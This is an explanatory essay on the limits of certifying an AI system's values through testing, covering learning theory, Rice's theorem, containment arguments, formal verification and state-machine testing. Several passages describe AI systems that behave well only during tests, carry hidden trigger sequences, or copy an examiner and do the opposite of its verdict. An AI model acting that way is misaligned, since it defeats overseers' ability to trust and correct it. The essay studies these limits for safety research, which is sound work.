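# What finite testing can and cannot establish about an AI system's values

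## What would it mean to certify an AI system's values by testing it?

Much of the testing that AI developers do before releasing a model measures skill, such as whether the model can write working software. A growing share examines what people loosely call the model's values, meaning whether it tells the truth, keeps to the limits its users set, and refrains from harming them when it has the chance. An examiner who wants to certify those values can test only a limited number of situations, but the verdict has to hold in situations nobody tested. Several branches of mathematics help determine when tests can justify such a verdict, including computability theory (the study of which questions a computer can settle at all), learning theory, statistics, game theory and cryptography. What can be established depends heavily on what the examiner wants to certify.

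### The examination

For example, a company might want to use an AI coding assistant on its payment software. The assistant reads a request and the existing code, then writes new code. The company worries that it might insert security flaws, such as a database query that pastes in whatever a customer types, which would let an attacker enter a command instead of a name. The assistant might do this by mistake, or only under some condition, such as when the code belongs to a particular bank. Before using the assistant, the company hires an examiner, which here means any person, organisation or program that tests a system and gives a verdict.

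The examiner wants to know the assistant's policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action given everything it has seen so far. That includes earlier messages and every file it has opened, so the same request can produce different code in the morning and in the afternoon. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) defines a policy as a set of probabilities over actions for each possible history, which allows the assistant to act differently even when the history is the same. When the examination ends, the examiner has only a transcript, the finite record of what the assistant was given and what it did.

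A behavioural property depends only on what a system does, not on how it was built. "Never writes a database query that an outsider can hijack" is behavioural, because two assistants that produce the same code in the same circumstances either both have the property or both lack it. "Has fewer than ten billion parameters" is not behavioural, because it describes how the system was built.

An examiner is sound if it never certifies a system that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every system that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone. An examiner that fails every assistant is sound, and one that passes every assistant is complete, but neither is useful to the company.

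What the examiner can see also matters. With black-box access, the examiner sees only inputs and outputs, which here are the requests and the code the assistant returns. With white-box access, the examiner can also inspect the assistant's own code, its weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity as it works.

### Three things a clean result might show

Suppose the examiner sends 10,000 requests and finds no flaw in any of the answers. The company could draw any of three conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

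- The test claim: the assistant behaved well on the tests.
- The behaviour claim: the assistant will behave well in every situation it may meet.
- The goal claim: the assistant has a goal, such as keeping the company's customers safe, from which good behaviour in new situations follows.

An examiner can settle the test claim by reading the transcript, provided they can recognise a flaw when they see it. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, lists recognising flaws among the main difficulties of the subject, because a system may take many complicated actions in a field its examiners understand poorly. Even its conduct on the tests is then hard to judge. For example, a competent reviewer can miss a weakness in encryption code.

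The behaviour claim is about the policy, and it covers only the situations the system "may meet". Carlsmith's concern is with dangerous inputs, meaning situations in which an AI system could successfully go rogue. The system has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it will actually encounter, not on every one that anyone can imagine. The company can therefore make the claim easier to satisfy by keeping the assistant to one programming language and away from the controls that release new software, but it cannot list all the situations that remain. Sheahan (2026), writing for OpenAI in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some failures appear only once a model meets the full range of real use, however much testing came before. Some situations are also too risky to stage. For example, an honest test of what a system would do with a real chance to escape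 human control requires giving it that chance.

People do make this kind of leap about each other. In Carlsmith's example, you can trust your best friend not to commit murder even though the friend has never had a good opportunity. That trust rests on a view of what the friend is like, which is close to the goal claim, rather than on checking each opportunity one at a time.

The goal claim concerns whatever produces the policy, and it reaches situations that the system will never be in. Imagine an assistant that would sabotage the payment software if it also controlled the release process, and imagine that the company never grants it that control. The behaviour claim is true of this assistant and the goal claim is false. For safety that may be good enough: *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motivations need only add up to safe behaviour on the dangerous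 inputs it in fact meets. But the company then has to be right about what the assistant will meet, for as long as it uses the assistant. A good goal is not sufficient by itself either, since an assistant that is trying to write secure code can still slip. The words "from which good behaviour follows" quietly assume competence as well. (Whether anyone can read a goal off a system's choices in the first place is a separate problem.)

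People who say that a system's values are aligned mean each of these claims at different times. One common usage reserves "aligned" for a system that is trying to do what its operator wants, which is a goal claim that does not require the system to be competent. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) defines alignment as a score that depends only on the system's outputs across all possible inputs, which is a version of the behaviour claim. Developers' reports rest mainly on tests. In the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that testing had found "a broadly well-aligned model, with low rates of undesirable behavior". The low rates are a test claim, but "broadly well-aligned" encourages readers to infer more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 discusses risk instead. It notes that the company had assessed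 another model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk", and adds that Opus 5 shows no new concerning properties. This is a forecast and should not be read as a certificate.

The ordinary meaning of "values" fits the goal claim best. When we say that a colleague has honest values, we are predicting how they will act in cases nobody has seen, and giving the reason. However, most of the mathematics is about the behaviour claim, and a proof about one of these claims may establish little about another.

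In a looser usage, a system also counts as misaligned because its actions had a bad result. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none, so harm alone cannot show whether a system is misaligned. Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance. For the coding assistant, the examiner would write down what counts as a flaw before sending the first request, because otherwise almost any later mishap could be taken as proof of bad values.

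### Why one flaw counts for more than ten thousand clean answers

"The assistant never writes flawed code" is a universal claim. One flawed answer would refute it, but ten thousand clean answers would not prove it, because the next one may be flawed. The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on this asymmetry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, no amount of experience can verify a universal law, but a single genuine counter-instance falsifies it. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) wrote similarly that tests can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none.

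If an assistant could receive N possible inputs, we can mark each one 1 if it leads to a flaw and 0 if it doesn't. *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials*, a paper on the limits of quantum computers, uses the question of whether a list of 0s and 1s contains a 1 to illustrate how much evidence a proof needs. A single 1 is enough to prove that the assistant has a flaw, but proving that it has none requires all N entries.

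In practice the asymmetry is less clear-cut. Popper acknowledged that an apparent counterexample may be an error of observation, and that someone must decide whether to accept it as genuine. Similarly, an examiner who flags a suspicious query may later find that another part of the program makes it harmless.

The asymmetry also holds for claims that something never happens, but some properties lack it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies an arrangement close to the running example, in which an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides whether each one may run. If the rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden operation, watching will eventually reveal every violation, but it will not show that every safe program is safe. If the rule is that every customer must eventually get an answer, watching will not reveal violations either,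 because a customer who has waited an hour may still get an answer in the next minute. Adding a deadline restores the asymmetry, because one late answer refutes the claim that every customer gets an answer within a minute.

One bad act can refute a claim about behaviour without refuting a claim about goals. A flaw in the transcript refutes "never writes flawed code", but the assistant may have been trying to write secure code and failed, since even careful programmers write insecure database queries. A single bad case also doesn't refute a claim about rates, such as Anthropic's "low rates", which has to be tested with statistics.

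### A million inputs and one flaw

The simplest impossibility argument in the subject turns the asymmetry into a theorem. Suppose the assistant can receive N different inputs, where each input is a whole situation, including files and earlier messages. Let S be a safe system, which writes sound code on all N. For each input x, let B<sub>x</sub> be a system that behaves exactly like S except on x, where it inserts a flaw. This gives one safe system and N bad ones. The examiner has black-box access and tests fewer than N inputs, but may choose each input based on earlier answers and may choose at random.

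Suppose the examiner passes S on every run, as a complete examiner must. In any one of those runs, the examiner asked fewer than N questions, so at least one input x went unasked. Now suppose we replace S with B<sub>x</sub> and repeat the run with the same coin tosses. The first question is the same, and B<sub>x</sub> gives the same answer as S. The second question is therefore the same too, and so on to the end. The examiner finishes with an identical transcript and has nothing else to go on, so it passes B<sub>x</sub>. The examiner is therefore not sound, however it chooses its questions and however fast its computer is.

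If N = 1,000,000 and the examiner asks 10,000 different questions drawn at random, the chance that they include a given bad input is 10,000 divided by 1,000,000, so the examiner catches a given bad system 1% of the time. Catching it 99% of the time takes 990,000 questions. An examiner who began at even odds between S and a bad system would still put the chance of a bad system at 49.7% after 10,000 clean answers.

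An examiner who concentrates on the inputs that look most suspicious will catch some bad systems every time and others never, but the average catch rate over all N of them still cannot exceed 1%. Relaxing completeness helps very little. An examiner who fails the safe system on 5% of runs will still pass some bad system on at least 94% of runs.

A million is also very small compared with the number of possible inputs. Dijkstra described a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. At some tens of microseconds each, trying all 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testing every member of a finite set does prove the absence of bugs, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, but even twenty-word requests drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words come in 10<sup>80</sup> forms.

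The proof is valid, so any doubt must concern its assumptions. One assumption is that a flaw on a single input matters. If requests arrived at random, B<sub>x</sub> would do damage about once in a million requests, which the company might accept. But an attacker who knows x can send it on purpose. Dijkstra gave another reason why a single flaw matters. The multiplier will perform only a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications in its lifetime, but its owners still want every possible one to be right because they don't know which ones they will need.

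The argument also assumes that every B<sub>x</sub> is a real possibility, and its conclusion depends mostly on this assumption. Agarwal's general version explicitly assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that agree on all of them but differ in whether they are aligned. The conclusion then follows in a few lines. Agarwal's own illustration suggests how much depends on the assumption. Each system there has a threshold between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 for any number above it. A system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on questions in the narrow gap between them, but an examiner who knows the cutoff for alignment can ask about 0.05 and tell the two apart at once. Unlike an answer from B<sub>x</sub>, which gives no information about x, one answer from a threshold system gives information about its answers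 to other questions.

Real coding assistants presumably fall between these extremes. Training does not set a model's behaviour on each input separately, so a habit of writing insecure queries should show up on many inputs. But developers can deliberately train a model to behave differently under certain conditions. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model that complied when there were explicit signs of a test and diverged without them.

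The last assumption is black-box access. Dijkstra concluded from the multiplier that the only hope of a convincing demonstration was to look at how the mechanism is built.

What an examiner can certify is limited in three ways. The first limit is computational, because even an examiner who has the complete program may be unable to work out what it will do. Rice's theorem is the best-known result of this kind. The second is a lack of information, as in the million-input argument, where the transcript fits more than one system and the examiner can't tell them apart with any amount of computing. The third is strategic behavior, since a system that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during the test.

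## Does Rice's theorem show that alignment cannot be checked?

Suppose the company gives the examiner the assistant's complete program, its weights, and as much computing time as the examination needs. The million-input argument no longer applies, because the examiner can study how the assistant produces its answers. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that limits even this examiner. The theorem is about a single method that has to work on every possible program, and the company only wants to know about one. Some recent papers nevertheless use it to argue that nobody can reliably verify or contain advanced AI.

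### The theorem and its proof

A property of programs is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given program has it. Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input and whether it gives one at all. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) states that such a property is decidable if and only if it is trivial, meaning that every program has it or none does. "Never outputs a database query that an outsider can hijack" is not trivial, because some programs have this property and others don't. So no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe, even by this narrow standard.

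The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt or run forever. If some algorithm H could do this, we could write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when it receives its own code as input. D runs forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "runs forever". If D receives its own code, H is wrong about D whichever output it gives, so H cannot exist.

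Next, suppose an examiner could decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs a hijackable query. Take any program Q and any input w, and write a new coding assistant, A, that responds to every request as follows:

1. Run Q on w, without showing the user anything.
2. If Q halts, output a hijackable query.

A is unsafe exactly when Q halts on w, so we can learn from the examiner's verdict on A whether Q halts on w. Since we can build such an assistant for any Q and w, the examiner would let us solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

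The argument doesn't depend on databases. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves the general theorem the same way. A program that runs forever without answering either has the property in question or lacks it. In either case, the proof uses a second program for which the opposite is true, and A behaves like that second program once Q has halted.

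The contradiction arises only for an examiner that is sound, complete and certain to finish. Suppose an examiner spends a week looking for a proof that a program is safe, passes the program if it finds one, and fails it otherwise. This examiner always finishes and never passes an unsafe program. Rice's theorem implies that it will fail some safe programs, but a company with only one assistant to check may never encounter them.

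### What people have concluded about AI

The best-known application is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). It models a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world and acts on it. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. The researchers prove that no algorithm can decide, for every R and D, whether running R on D harms humans. Their proof uses a program with the same structure as assistant A, which runs an arbitrary program in isolation and then calls a procedure that harms people. They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program that any computer can run, and that at least one of its instructions is harmful. They conclude that containment is incomputable, and that the best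 we can hope for is a small but positive error rate.

That conclusion depends on the words "lets it act otherwise", which make allowing every harmless action part of the definition of containment. A box that never opens would prevent all harm, but it wouldn't count as containment under this definition. The unavoidable errors could therefore all be cases where the control strategy stops a harmless action, and it might never allow a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues note that the most secure box could make the machine useless, but that is a different problem from the machine being dangerous.

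They also wrote that any non-trivial property of a machine is undecidable, giving "display superintelligence" as one example. Fox objects that this stretches Rice's theorem too far, because the theorem covers what a machine computes and not how it does so. Having exactly 100 internal states, for example, is a non-trivial property of a machine, and it is easy to check. The objection doesn't affect the behaviour claim from the previous section, which is about what the system does, but it does affect the goal claim. If two programs could give the same output for every input while pursuing different goals, then having a good goal is not a property of what a program computes, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it directly. The question may still be undecidable for some other reason, and settling it first requires a definition of "goal" precise enough to reason about.

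Gumbau Mezquita concludes more broadly that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive general AI infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. (Agarwal describes a related three-way trade-off for testing.) Gumbau Mezquita presents this as a permanent tension between safety and generality, but it is still possible to give up one of the three demands, and Gumbau Mezquita lists ways to do this. One is to require the AI to attach a formal proof of safety to each action before taking it. Checking such a proof is fast, but the AI then cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complicated.

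*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues from Rice's theorem that, because no method can check every AI, we should build only the kinds we can check.

### A robot that misbehaves if it passes

Rice's theorem is about programs that take one input and then either give one output or run forever. A chatbot or robot instead keeps reading inputs and responding promptly to each, possibly without end. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, point out that Rice's theorem therefore doesn't automatically apply to such systems, and they prove two new theorems that do.

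Their robot repeats a cycle in which it reads its sensors, does a limited amount of computing, and acts. Its behaviour is the set of all endless sequences of readings and actions it could produce. The robot has a property, such as always obeying the traffic rules, only if every one of those sequences has it.

The first theorem is that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property from the robot's program. The proof uses the fact that a robot can work on a long calculation in the background, a few steps per cycle, while it does something else. Let the background calculation be a program Q that may or may not halt. The construction depends on whether a robot that does nothing at all has the property:

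- If a robot that does nothing has the property, as with "never injures anyone", take some robot that lacks it. Build a robot that stands idle until Q halts and then acts like the bad robot.
- If a robot that does nothing lacks the property, as with "delivers every parcel", take some robot that has it. Build a robot that acts like the good robot until Q halts and then stands idle forever.

Either way, the new robot lacks the property exactly when Q halts, so an algorithm that could decide the property could also solve the halting problem. The proof assumes that earlier idleness or activity doesn't excuse a later violation, which seems reasonable for most safety rules. It also assumes that the robot has unlimited memory or can use an outside computer that does. This robot always responds on time, but what it will do over an endless run is undecidable.

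In the second theorem the examiner is much more powerful. It doesn't have to be an algorithm, and it can read the robot's whole program, choose what the robot encounters, and watch for any finite length of time before it answers yes or no. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen still find a robot that it gets wrong. For a property like "never injures anyone", the robot behaves well until the examiner gives its verdict. If the robot passes, it starts to injure people, and if it fails, it behaves well forever, so the verdict is wrong either way.

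This sounds a lot like the worry that an AI system will behave well only until its developers trust it, but the result implies less about real examinations than it appears to.

The robot has to learn the verdict, so the proof assumes it can see the examiner's progress. This assumption is not far-fetched. A company could keep the verdict secret, but it would struggle to hide from the assistant that its work is now real, and that would reveal the verdict. Melo and colleagues describe a system that doesn't need to be told the verdict. It carries a copy of the examiner's program, runs that copy on its own code, and then does the opposite of what the examiner concludes. This only works if the examiner is a program that the system can copy and has time to run, so it wouldn't work against a human examiner or one who keeps some of the tests secret.

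The proof also requires the examiner to reach the same verdict on a robot in every session. An examiner who is never wrong would do this anyway, since the robot either has the property or lacks it. Real examiners are sometimes wrong, and their verdict may depend on which tests they happen to pick. Suppose an examiner passes this robot in a random 1% of sessions. The robot could then pass and hurt someone, so it lacks the property, and the examiner is right in the 99% of sessions when the robot fails. The theorem rules out an examiner who is always right, but not this one.

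Finally, an examiner might always fail this robot. The verdict is technically a mistake, because the robot then behaves perfectly. The examiner is incomplete but still sound, and the mistake does the company very little harm. The company wants to know how the robot would act if it passed, and "fail" is the right answer to that question. An examiner who can read the program may well find the instruction to misbehave after a pass, and can fail the robot for that reason alone.

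Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", components that stop a robot from acting unethically while it operates. I don't think their proof shows that.

A governor can block the robot's next action whenever it can't confirm that the action is safe, so it doesn't have to predict the robot's whole future. It will block some harmless actions as a result. This works only where doing nothing is safe, which isn't true of a car on a motorway.

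### One program rather than all programs

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, is the main reply to these arguments. It points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

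Alfonseca and colleagues tried to rule out this reply by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This answer is weaker today than it was in 2021, because coding assistants routinely run code they have just written or downloaded. For such an assistant, whether a request will lead to harm can be undecidable across all possible requests, since a request may contain any program. But the company doesn't have to decide this for each request. It can make the assistant run unfamiliar code in an isolated environment with a time limit, then try to prove that nothing in that environment can reach the payment system. That proof would be about one particular piece of software, the one that isolates the code.

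Proofs of this kind used to take experts years, but AI has made them much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic expressed the expected outcomes of these tests as properties of the compiled programs, and Claude wrote formal proofs of those properties for 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. Each proof shows that the program will exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error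 or a failed internal check.

The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so testing can cover only a negligible fraction of them. A proof can cover them all because it reasons from the code. If a program compares a position with the length of a list before every read, and stops when the position is too large, then no input can make it read past the end of the list. The examiner in the million-input argument saw only the answers, so could not reason this way.

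Nor does anyone have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Claude's proofs went through Rocq, a program that checks each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker itself is small, and people have verified it separately. (Whether a system can prove its own good behaviour to a weaker examiner is a further question.)

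Anthropic did not succeed with every program and is publishing the statements it could not prove. These failures are compatible with Rice's theorem but are not evidence for it. The programs had fixed memory and inputs of limited size, so the questions about them were decidable in principle, and the missing proofs were presumably hard to find.

### Memory safety is easier to state than good values

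EconoTimes notes that the proofs cover only particular entry points, in a simplified model of one type of processor and operating system, and do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a verification company in *The proof is in the spec*, warn more generally that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification (a precise statement of what the program should do). They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the bottleneck.

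Wayne (2026) makes a similar point in *What TLA+ can and can't check* about TLA+, a language for describing complex systems so that a computer can check the design. An engineer has to state a property before the computer can check it. For example, they can state that at most one traffic light is green now and in every future state. The computer can check this because "light" and "green" both refer to things in the model.

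Memory safety roughly means that a program only reads and writes memory that belongs to it. As with the traffic lights, the model contains everything needed to check this, namely the memory and the record of what belongs to whom. But the company's customers aren't in the computer's memory, so a proof of "keeps the company's customers safe" would need a model of them, of the attackers, and of what happens to stolen data. The right answer also depends on the purpose of the request. A hijackable query is a serious flaw in a live payment system, but it is what a teacher wants when preparing a lesson on security. People also disagree about what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable in exchange for a useful product.

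It helps to break off parts of the definition that are easier to state. For example, "every database query passes the customer's text as data, never as part of the command" is a precise rule, and following it removes the flaw the company fears most. An assistant that always followed this rule could still lie about its work or leak a password. The company can add rules about those too, but nobody can prove the list is complete without the full definition that the list was meant to replace.

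Even with a perfect specification, an AI model would be harder to verify than the libraries. Programmers wrote the libraries one instruction at a time, and a proof can use the structure they put in. An AI model's behaviour comes mostly from weights set during training, and no line of its code checks whether an answer is honest before sending it. An examiner would have to prove something about billions of numbers whose individual purpose nobody knows.

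### Finite machines and very large numbers

Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to any real computer, because it assumes unlimited memory. A machine with M bits of memory can be in at most 2<sup>M</sup> different states. If it receives no new input and is still running after 2<sup>M</sup> steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. We can therefore find out whether it halts by running it for 2<sup>M</sup> steps.

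For most machines we would have to wait far too long. Melo and colleagues give the example of one megabit of memory, which is tiny by current standards but allows 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> states. Gumbau Mezquita compares this to chess, which has about 10<sup>44</sup> positions. A computer could in principle find the best move in each by working backwards from the end of the game, but no computer will ever get through them all.

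Unlike a general program, which may run forever, a neural network always finishes a pass, because each pass consists of a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. Melo and colleagues observe that an examiner can decide whether a network with an L-bit input is aligned by trying all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs, provided some function can judge each output. As with Dijkstra's multiplying circuit, however, trying them all would take far too long.

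An examiner with white-box access can do better than trying every input. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative number with zero. Once we fix which units pass their number on and which give zero, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, and a computer can quickly check whether any input with that pattern produces a forbidden output. But a network with n units can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> patterns to check.

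In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed violation is therefore easy to confirm, but nobody knows a method that finds violations quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. The proof translates each logic puzzle into a network that can produce a forbidden output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for checking networks would therefore also solve these famously hard puzzles quickly.

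The same paper shows that verification can still succeed in practice despite such a result. Its networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions, had 300 ReLU units each. That allows up to about 10<sup>90</sup> patterns, but the researchers' tool could discard most of them without examining each one, and it proved several safety properties. By 2022 the annual competition for such tools included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But the properties checked at that scale are modest, typically that a very small change to one particular picture won't change its label. Many language models are over a thousand times larger, and questions about their values are very different from questions about picture labels.

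Gumbau Mezquita argues that the finite problem is even harder for a self-improving AI. If the language for stating safety properties is rich enough, checking even one fixed, finite system can be PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, this is a worst-case result. It shows that some properties are intractable to check, but the one an examiner cares about may not be.

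### Building only systems that can be checked

Melo and colleagues propose starting with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. We could build infinitely many systems this way, each with its own proof. They also want every system to halt after a limited number of steps, because allowing a system to run forever brings the undecidability back. A language model producing a single answer meets this requirement, since developers cap the answer's length. An agent that repeatedly calls the model and reads the results may never stop, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces it to.

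Halting makes the question of alignment decidable, but it does not make a system aligned, as they acknowledge. Deciding the question can still take longer than the age of the universe. The more useful part of the proposal is a filter, in which a judge function checks each output before anyone receives it. Approved outputs go through, and the system replaces the rest with a harmless substitute, such as a refusal. The combined system is then aligned by the judge's standard on every possible input, and nobody has to understand the model inside.

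Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite, halting machines only moves the difficulty elsewhere. An examiner can in principle check any one finite system, but an AI that rewrites itself may become a different one, so the guarantee has to cover every system it might become. The logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a statement holds in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for some self-rewriting rules, no algorithm can tell for every system whether its next version will keep a given safety property. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "stays safe after the next change".

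CSER's reply also works here. Melo and colleagues don't need a method that covers every finite system, because they only propose to build systems that come with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that the theorem about rewriting no longer applies if the AI may only make changes from a small, fixed set, though this would somewhat limit its ability to improve itself. The filter seems to survive the objection too, because if the AI can rewrite the model but cannot change the filter or the counter, every output still has to pass the judge, however the model changes.

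Melo and colleagues call the judge the main practical difficulty. Companies already use something similar in filters such as Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block harmful outputs from language models. But developers train these filters on examples, which doesn't prove that they work correctly, so the company would have to certify the filter instead of the assistant. A judge that sees one output at a time would also miss harm that builds up over several outputs that each look innocent.

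A coding assistant's output is itself a program, and Rice showed that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. The judge can still be sound if it is strict. For example, it could approve only code in which every database query follows the rule about passing customers' text as data, and reject everything else, including some safe code. Programmers could usually rewrite the rejected code in a form that the judge accepts.

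## When can finitely many tests identify a system?

A proof about a program can cover every input because the examiner reads the code. An examiner with only black-box access must know something about the system beforehand to generalize from a few inputs to all of them. For example, if a device's memory can hold only two different values, a handful of tests may be enough to determine everything it will ever do. Researchers have studied what testers can conclude from such knowledge since the 1950s, first for simple machines and later for communication software.

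### Machines of known and unknown size

Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, trace the subject to Edward Moore's 1956 paper on "gedanken-experiments", or thought experiments, with sealed machines. Such a machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. The current state and the input alone determine its output and its next state, so past inputs affect its behavior only through the current state. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, give the example of a turnstile, which is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push on the unlocked bar lets one person through and locks it again.

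Suppose the examiner doesn't know how many states the turnstile has. In any finite list of tests, the longest has some number of inputs, N. A faulty turnstile could count its inputs, work perfectly for the first N, and then jam, so it would pass every test. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with* notes that no algorithm can identify every machine of this kind when the number of states is unknown.

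Finitely many tests are enough if the examiner knows that the turnstile has at most m states. If two states of a machine with r states behave differently, some sequence of at most r − 1 inputs distinguishes them. We can treat any two candidate machines as one machine with at most 2m states, so if the candidates ever behave differently, some sequence of at most 2m − 1 inputs distinguishes them. An examiner who tries every sequence of 2m − 1 inputs, resetting the turnstile before each, therefore eliminates every candidate that would ever behave differently from the real one. With at most two states and two possible inputs, this takes eight tests of three inputs each. The examiner can then predict the turnstile's response to any sequence of coins and pushes.

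### Checking a machine against its design

Trying every sequence is wasteful if the examiner already knows how the machine ought to behave and only wants to check that it does. Engineers call this conformance testing. Vaandrager, in *A New Perspective on Conformance Testing Based on Apartness*, explains a method that Vasilevskii and Chow found independently. It assumes that the real machine has at most k more states than its specification. The examiner does the following:

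1. For each state in the specification, find a sequence of inputs that leads to it.
2. Find a set of sequences whose outputs tell any two of these states apart.
3. Go to each state, try every sequence of up to k + 1 further inputs, and use the sequences from step 2 to check where the machine has ended up.

For a turnstile with no extra states, this comes to three tests: push, push; coin, coin, push; and coin, push, push. The bar resists in some of these tests and gives way in others, so the machine must have at least two states. The tests also check what a coin and a push do in each state, which is all there is to check if the machine has no other states.

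Lee and Yannakakis report that if the machine has no extra states and can be reliably reset, the total number of inputs needed for testing grows at most in proportion to pn<sup>3</sup>, where n is the number of states and p is the number of possible inputs. A machine with ten times as many states may need a thousand times as much testing, which is often feasible.

Each extra state adds far more tests, because it lengthens the sequences in step 3 by one input and so multiplies their number by p. Vaandrager and Melse find it "somewhat surprising" that so much research relies on a small limit, because each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. They also give an example in which the limit is wrong. A list of five tests catches every faulty turnstile with up to three states, but a faulty turnstile with five states passes all five, even though two paying customers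 in a row (coin, push, coin, push) would expose it.

### The combination lock

Moore knew how bad this could get and gave the combination lock as an example. Suppose a lock has ten buttons and opens after the right sequence of eight presses. It only has to store how much of the code has been entered, from zero presses to seven, so it needs eight states, or three bits of memory.

Suppose the specification is a machine that never opens, which has a single state. The lock has seven extra states, so the Vasilevskii–Chow method has to try all 10<sup>8</sup> sequences of eight symbols, which would take more than three years at one test per second. No other method can do much better. Any of the 100 million codes might open the lock, and each button press completes at most one run of eight symbols, so ruling them all out takes at least 100 million presses. The examiner gets no hints, because the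 lock does nothing visible until all eight symbols are correct.

Identification is possible in principle because the examiner knows the number of states, which is small, but 10,000 tests would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the code. A fourth bit of memory would allow a code of sixteen symbols and raise the number of tests needed to 10<sup>16</sup>. A coding assistant that inserts a flaw whenever eight particular words appear in order is like a lock with a button for every word. With 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>32</sup> possible codes.

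Most machines are much easier to test than the worst case. If a machine has a million states, finding out which of two possible states it started in can take 999,999 inputs. For almost all machines of that size with ten possible inputs and two possible outputs, it takes about five, according to a formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. "Almost all" here counts every possible machine equally, but someone who wanted to hide a fault would not pick a machine at random.

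Vaandrager and Melse assume that the examiner can reach every hidden state within k inputs of a place the tests already visit, rather than limiting the number of hidden states. For example, one model of the software that handles internet connections in the FreeBSD operating system has 55 states and 13 inputs. With k = 2, the assumption allows faulty versions with up to 9,309 states. They prove that two established ways of generating tests already catch every fault in this much larger class. This guarantee still doesn't cover the combination lock, because its last state is seven presses deep. It seems reasonable to expect an accidental bug to lie close to ordinary use, but there is no reason to expect this of a planted trigger.

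### Learning from counterexamples

In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed how much an examiner can gain from a helper who knows the machine. The examiner can run ordinary tests and can also propose a complete model of the machine. The helper either confirms the model or gives a counterexample, a sequence of inputs on which the model and the machine differ. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) lists this work on learning from queries and counterexamples as important progress.

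With this help, the examiner can identify any machine with n states, using a number of questions that grows only polynomially with n and the length of the longest counterexample. Each counterexample reveals at least one state missing from the model, so the examiner needs fewer than n counterexamples. For the combination lock, the examiner might first propose a machine that never opens, and the helper would reply with the code. The examiner could then work out the rest of the lock with fewer than a thousand ordinary tests.

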